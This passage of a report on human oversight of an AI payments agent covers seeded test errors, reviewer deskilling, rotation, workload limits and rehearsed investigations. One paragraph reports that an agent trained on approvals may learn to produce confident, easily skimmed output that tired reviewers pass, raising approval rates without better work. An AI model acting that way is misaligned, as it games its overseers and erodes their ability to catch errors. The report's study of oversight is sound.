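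The company would notice a sharp decline sooner. If reviewers still caught 60% of errors, they would have less than a 1% chance of catching six or fewer of the 20 cases seeded in a month.

These calculations assume that seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones. Seeding one case a day also raises the share of faulty items from 0.2% to about 2%. That probably helps reviewers stay alert, since people often miss rare targets, but they may catch a smaller share of errors if the company stops seeding.

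### Running the tests safely and fairly

A seeded case must never trigger a real payment. The payment gateway should hold a list of seeded cases and block their payments even after approval, while the reviewer's screen looks the same as usual. The cases must also stay out of the accounts, the real supplier records and anything the agent will read later.

A reviewer who does the job properly will phone the supplier, so the company needs either a few real suppliers who have agreed to take part or fictional ones whose phone numbers reach the person running the test. The software should reveal that the case was a test as soon as the reviewer decides. Otherwise, the reviewer may freeze a genuine supplier's account or call the bank. Reviewers must treat every suspicious payment as real until they are told it is a test, because someone who assumes that an odd payment is a test may release a fraudulent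 one.

Someone might also later relabel a real mistake as a test. To rule this out, the tester can give the external auditor a hash of the list of test cases before they enter the queue.

A bank that tests its loan officers should use invented applicants. If it planted a wrong recommendation in a real person's file and the officer missed it, the bank could wrongly deny that person a loan.

Reviewers should know that seeded cases exist and what the company will do with the results, but not when the cases will arrive. Managers could misuse the results to rate staff, as they could misuse review times. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed case with a break, a change of task or retraining.

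Small samples are a further reason not to punish people. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors on average has about a one-in-six chance of catching four or fewer out of ten. If both reviewers miss the same case, the company should examine the packet first, because the screen may have shown nothing that would reveal the fault.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

A good score this year may not last. Bainbridge (1983) argued that people's skills deteriorate when they don't use them, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring an automatic process may now be inexperienced. That operator still has to take over when the automation fails. In studies she cited, experienced operators moved an industrial process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target.

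The best-known recent evidence comes from a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the study compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

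The study was not randomised, so a seasonal effect, a different mix of patients or some other trend could explain the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about blaming AI alone. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

A Norwegian trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after it was withdrawn, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors did better while they had AI but showed no significant change after it was withdrawn.

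The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Their study also used a less established measure, and some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase. Payments reviewers are more like the Polish doctors, because the agent stays in use. But doctors in both studies still performed every colonoscopy themselves, while the reviewers no longer prepare payments, so they could lose more skill than either group.

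Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." They add that developers may train agents on users' approvals, a problem Bainbridge did not have to consider. A tired reviewer approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so the next version of the agent may produce more of it, and approvals will rise even though the work has not improved. At the payments company, ordinary software fills in the packet, so the agent has less opportunity to influence the reviewer.

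Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, often as part of a multi-step plan. This difference makes oversight harder with agents, but how much skill reviewers lose remains uncertain. A company therefore has reason to measure it by comparing seeded-case scores over time and testing how well reviewers find errors without the agent's help.

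### Practice, rotation and workload limits

Practice without the agent is the most direct remedy for lost skill. Each reviewer could spend an hour a week preparing payments from the original invoices and contracts. This would replace two reviews a day and, with the daily seeded case, leave four of the seven random checks. The evidence that this practice would help is indirect. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports several studies in which airport screeners needed recurrent training to maintain high detection performance, and international rules require such training.

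Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotation, in which people move between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. This breaks up long runs of similar approvals, and a newcomer may question something that the regular reviewer has stopped noticing. But rotation may also move away a reviewer who has dealt with a supplier for years and could recognise at once that an email doesn't sound like the supplier's finance director. A small company also needs at least three trained reviewers before anyone can rotate. Moving people between tasks within the day would keep more of their knowledge of suppliers than moving them to another department for six months.

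Workload limits are harder to adopt. The company can complete 60 reviews a day only if both reviewers work their full six hours without a break. If they took a ten-minute break in every hour, they would complete 50, three fewer than the company has already committed to. It would then have to raise its $15,000 threshold or pay for more reviewer time. A limit gives little protection if managers suspend it on busy days, so the software should stop assigning payments to a reviewer who has reached the daily maximum and hold the rest.

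These measures all cost money, and a manager might ask why the company should keep a checkpoint that seldom stops anything. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that a checkpoint that rarely intervenes may still be necessary for audit or accountability, provided the bank can explain which risk it controls. A payments reviewer who stops only one theft in two years may still save the company $480,000. But the company needs seeded cases to know whether the reviewer would catch such a theft.

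### Rehearsing an investigation

Seeded cases test the reviewers. To test the record, the company can ask an outsider to reconstruct one past decision from its file alone, before an auditor or court has to do the same. The rehearsal could work like this:

1. Someone outside the payments team picks a decision at random from several months ago. Refusals are eligible as well as approvals.
2. The outsider, perhaps an accountant from another company, receives the record with the result removed, to guard against hindsight and outcome bias. They may not question the reviewer or anyone else involved.
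3. They write down who decided, under what mandate, on what information, with what alternatives and why, then judge whether the decision was reasonable at the time.
4. Where the record does not settle a question, they answer "unsure".
5. Only then does the outsider learn the result and interview the reviewer, to see where the reconstruction was wrong.

*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, used similar rules for its human annotators. They worked only from a packet, judged each action by the information available at the time, and answered "Unsure" when the record didn't settle a question. Two of the researchers separately answered six questions on each of ten cases and agreed on all 60 answers. Such agreement suggests that a record is clear, but two people who read the same incomplete file can also agree on a false account.

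The company should also time the exercise, because a file that takes three weeks to assemble, or that only one engineer knows how to retrieve, may be no use when a regulator sets a deadline. Even ten successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of 26%. The rehearsal is useful mainly for its "unsure" answers, because each one identifies something the company could start recording.

Suppose the outsider receives the file on the $480,000 payment. It shows that the reviewer saw a matching payee, opened nothing else and approved the payment. To judge whether that was reasonable, the outsider needs to know whether the reviewer could have opened the supplier's change history from that screen. The file lists what the reviewer opened but not what was available to open, so the outsider has to answer "unsure". The company should add a field listing what was available, so that an outsider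 can tell whether the reviewer neglected to check the history or had no way to check it.
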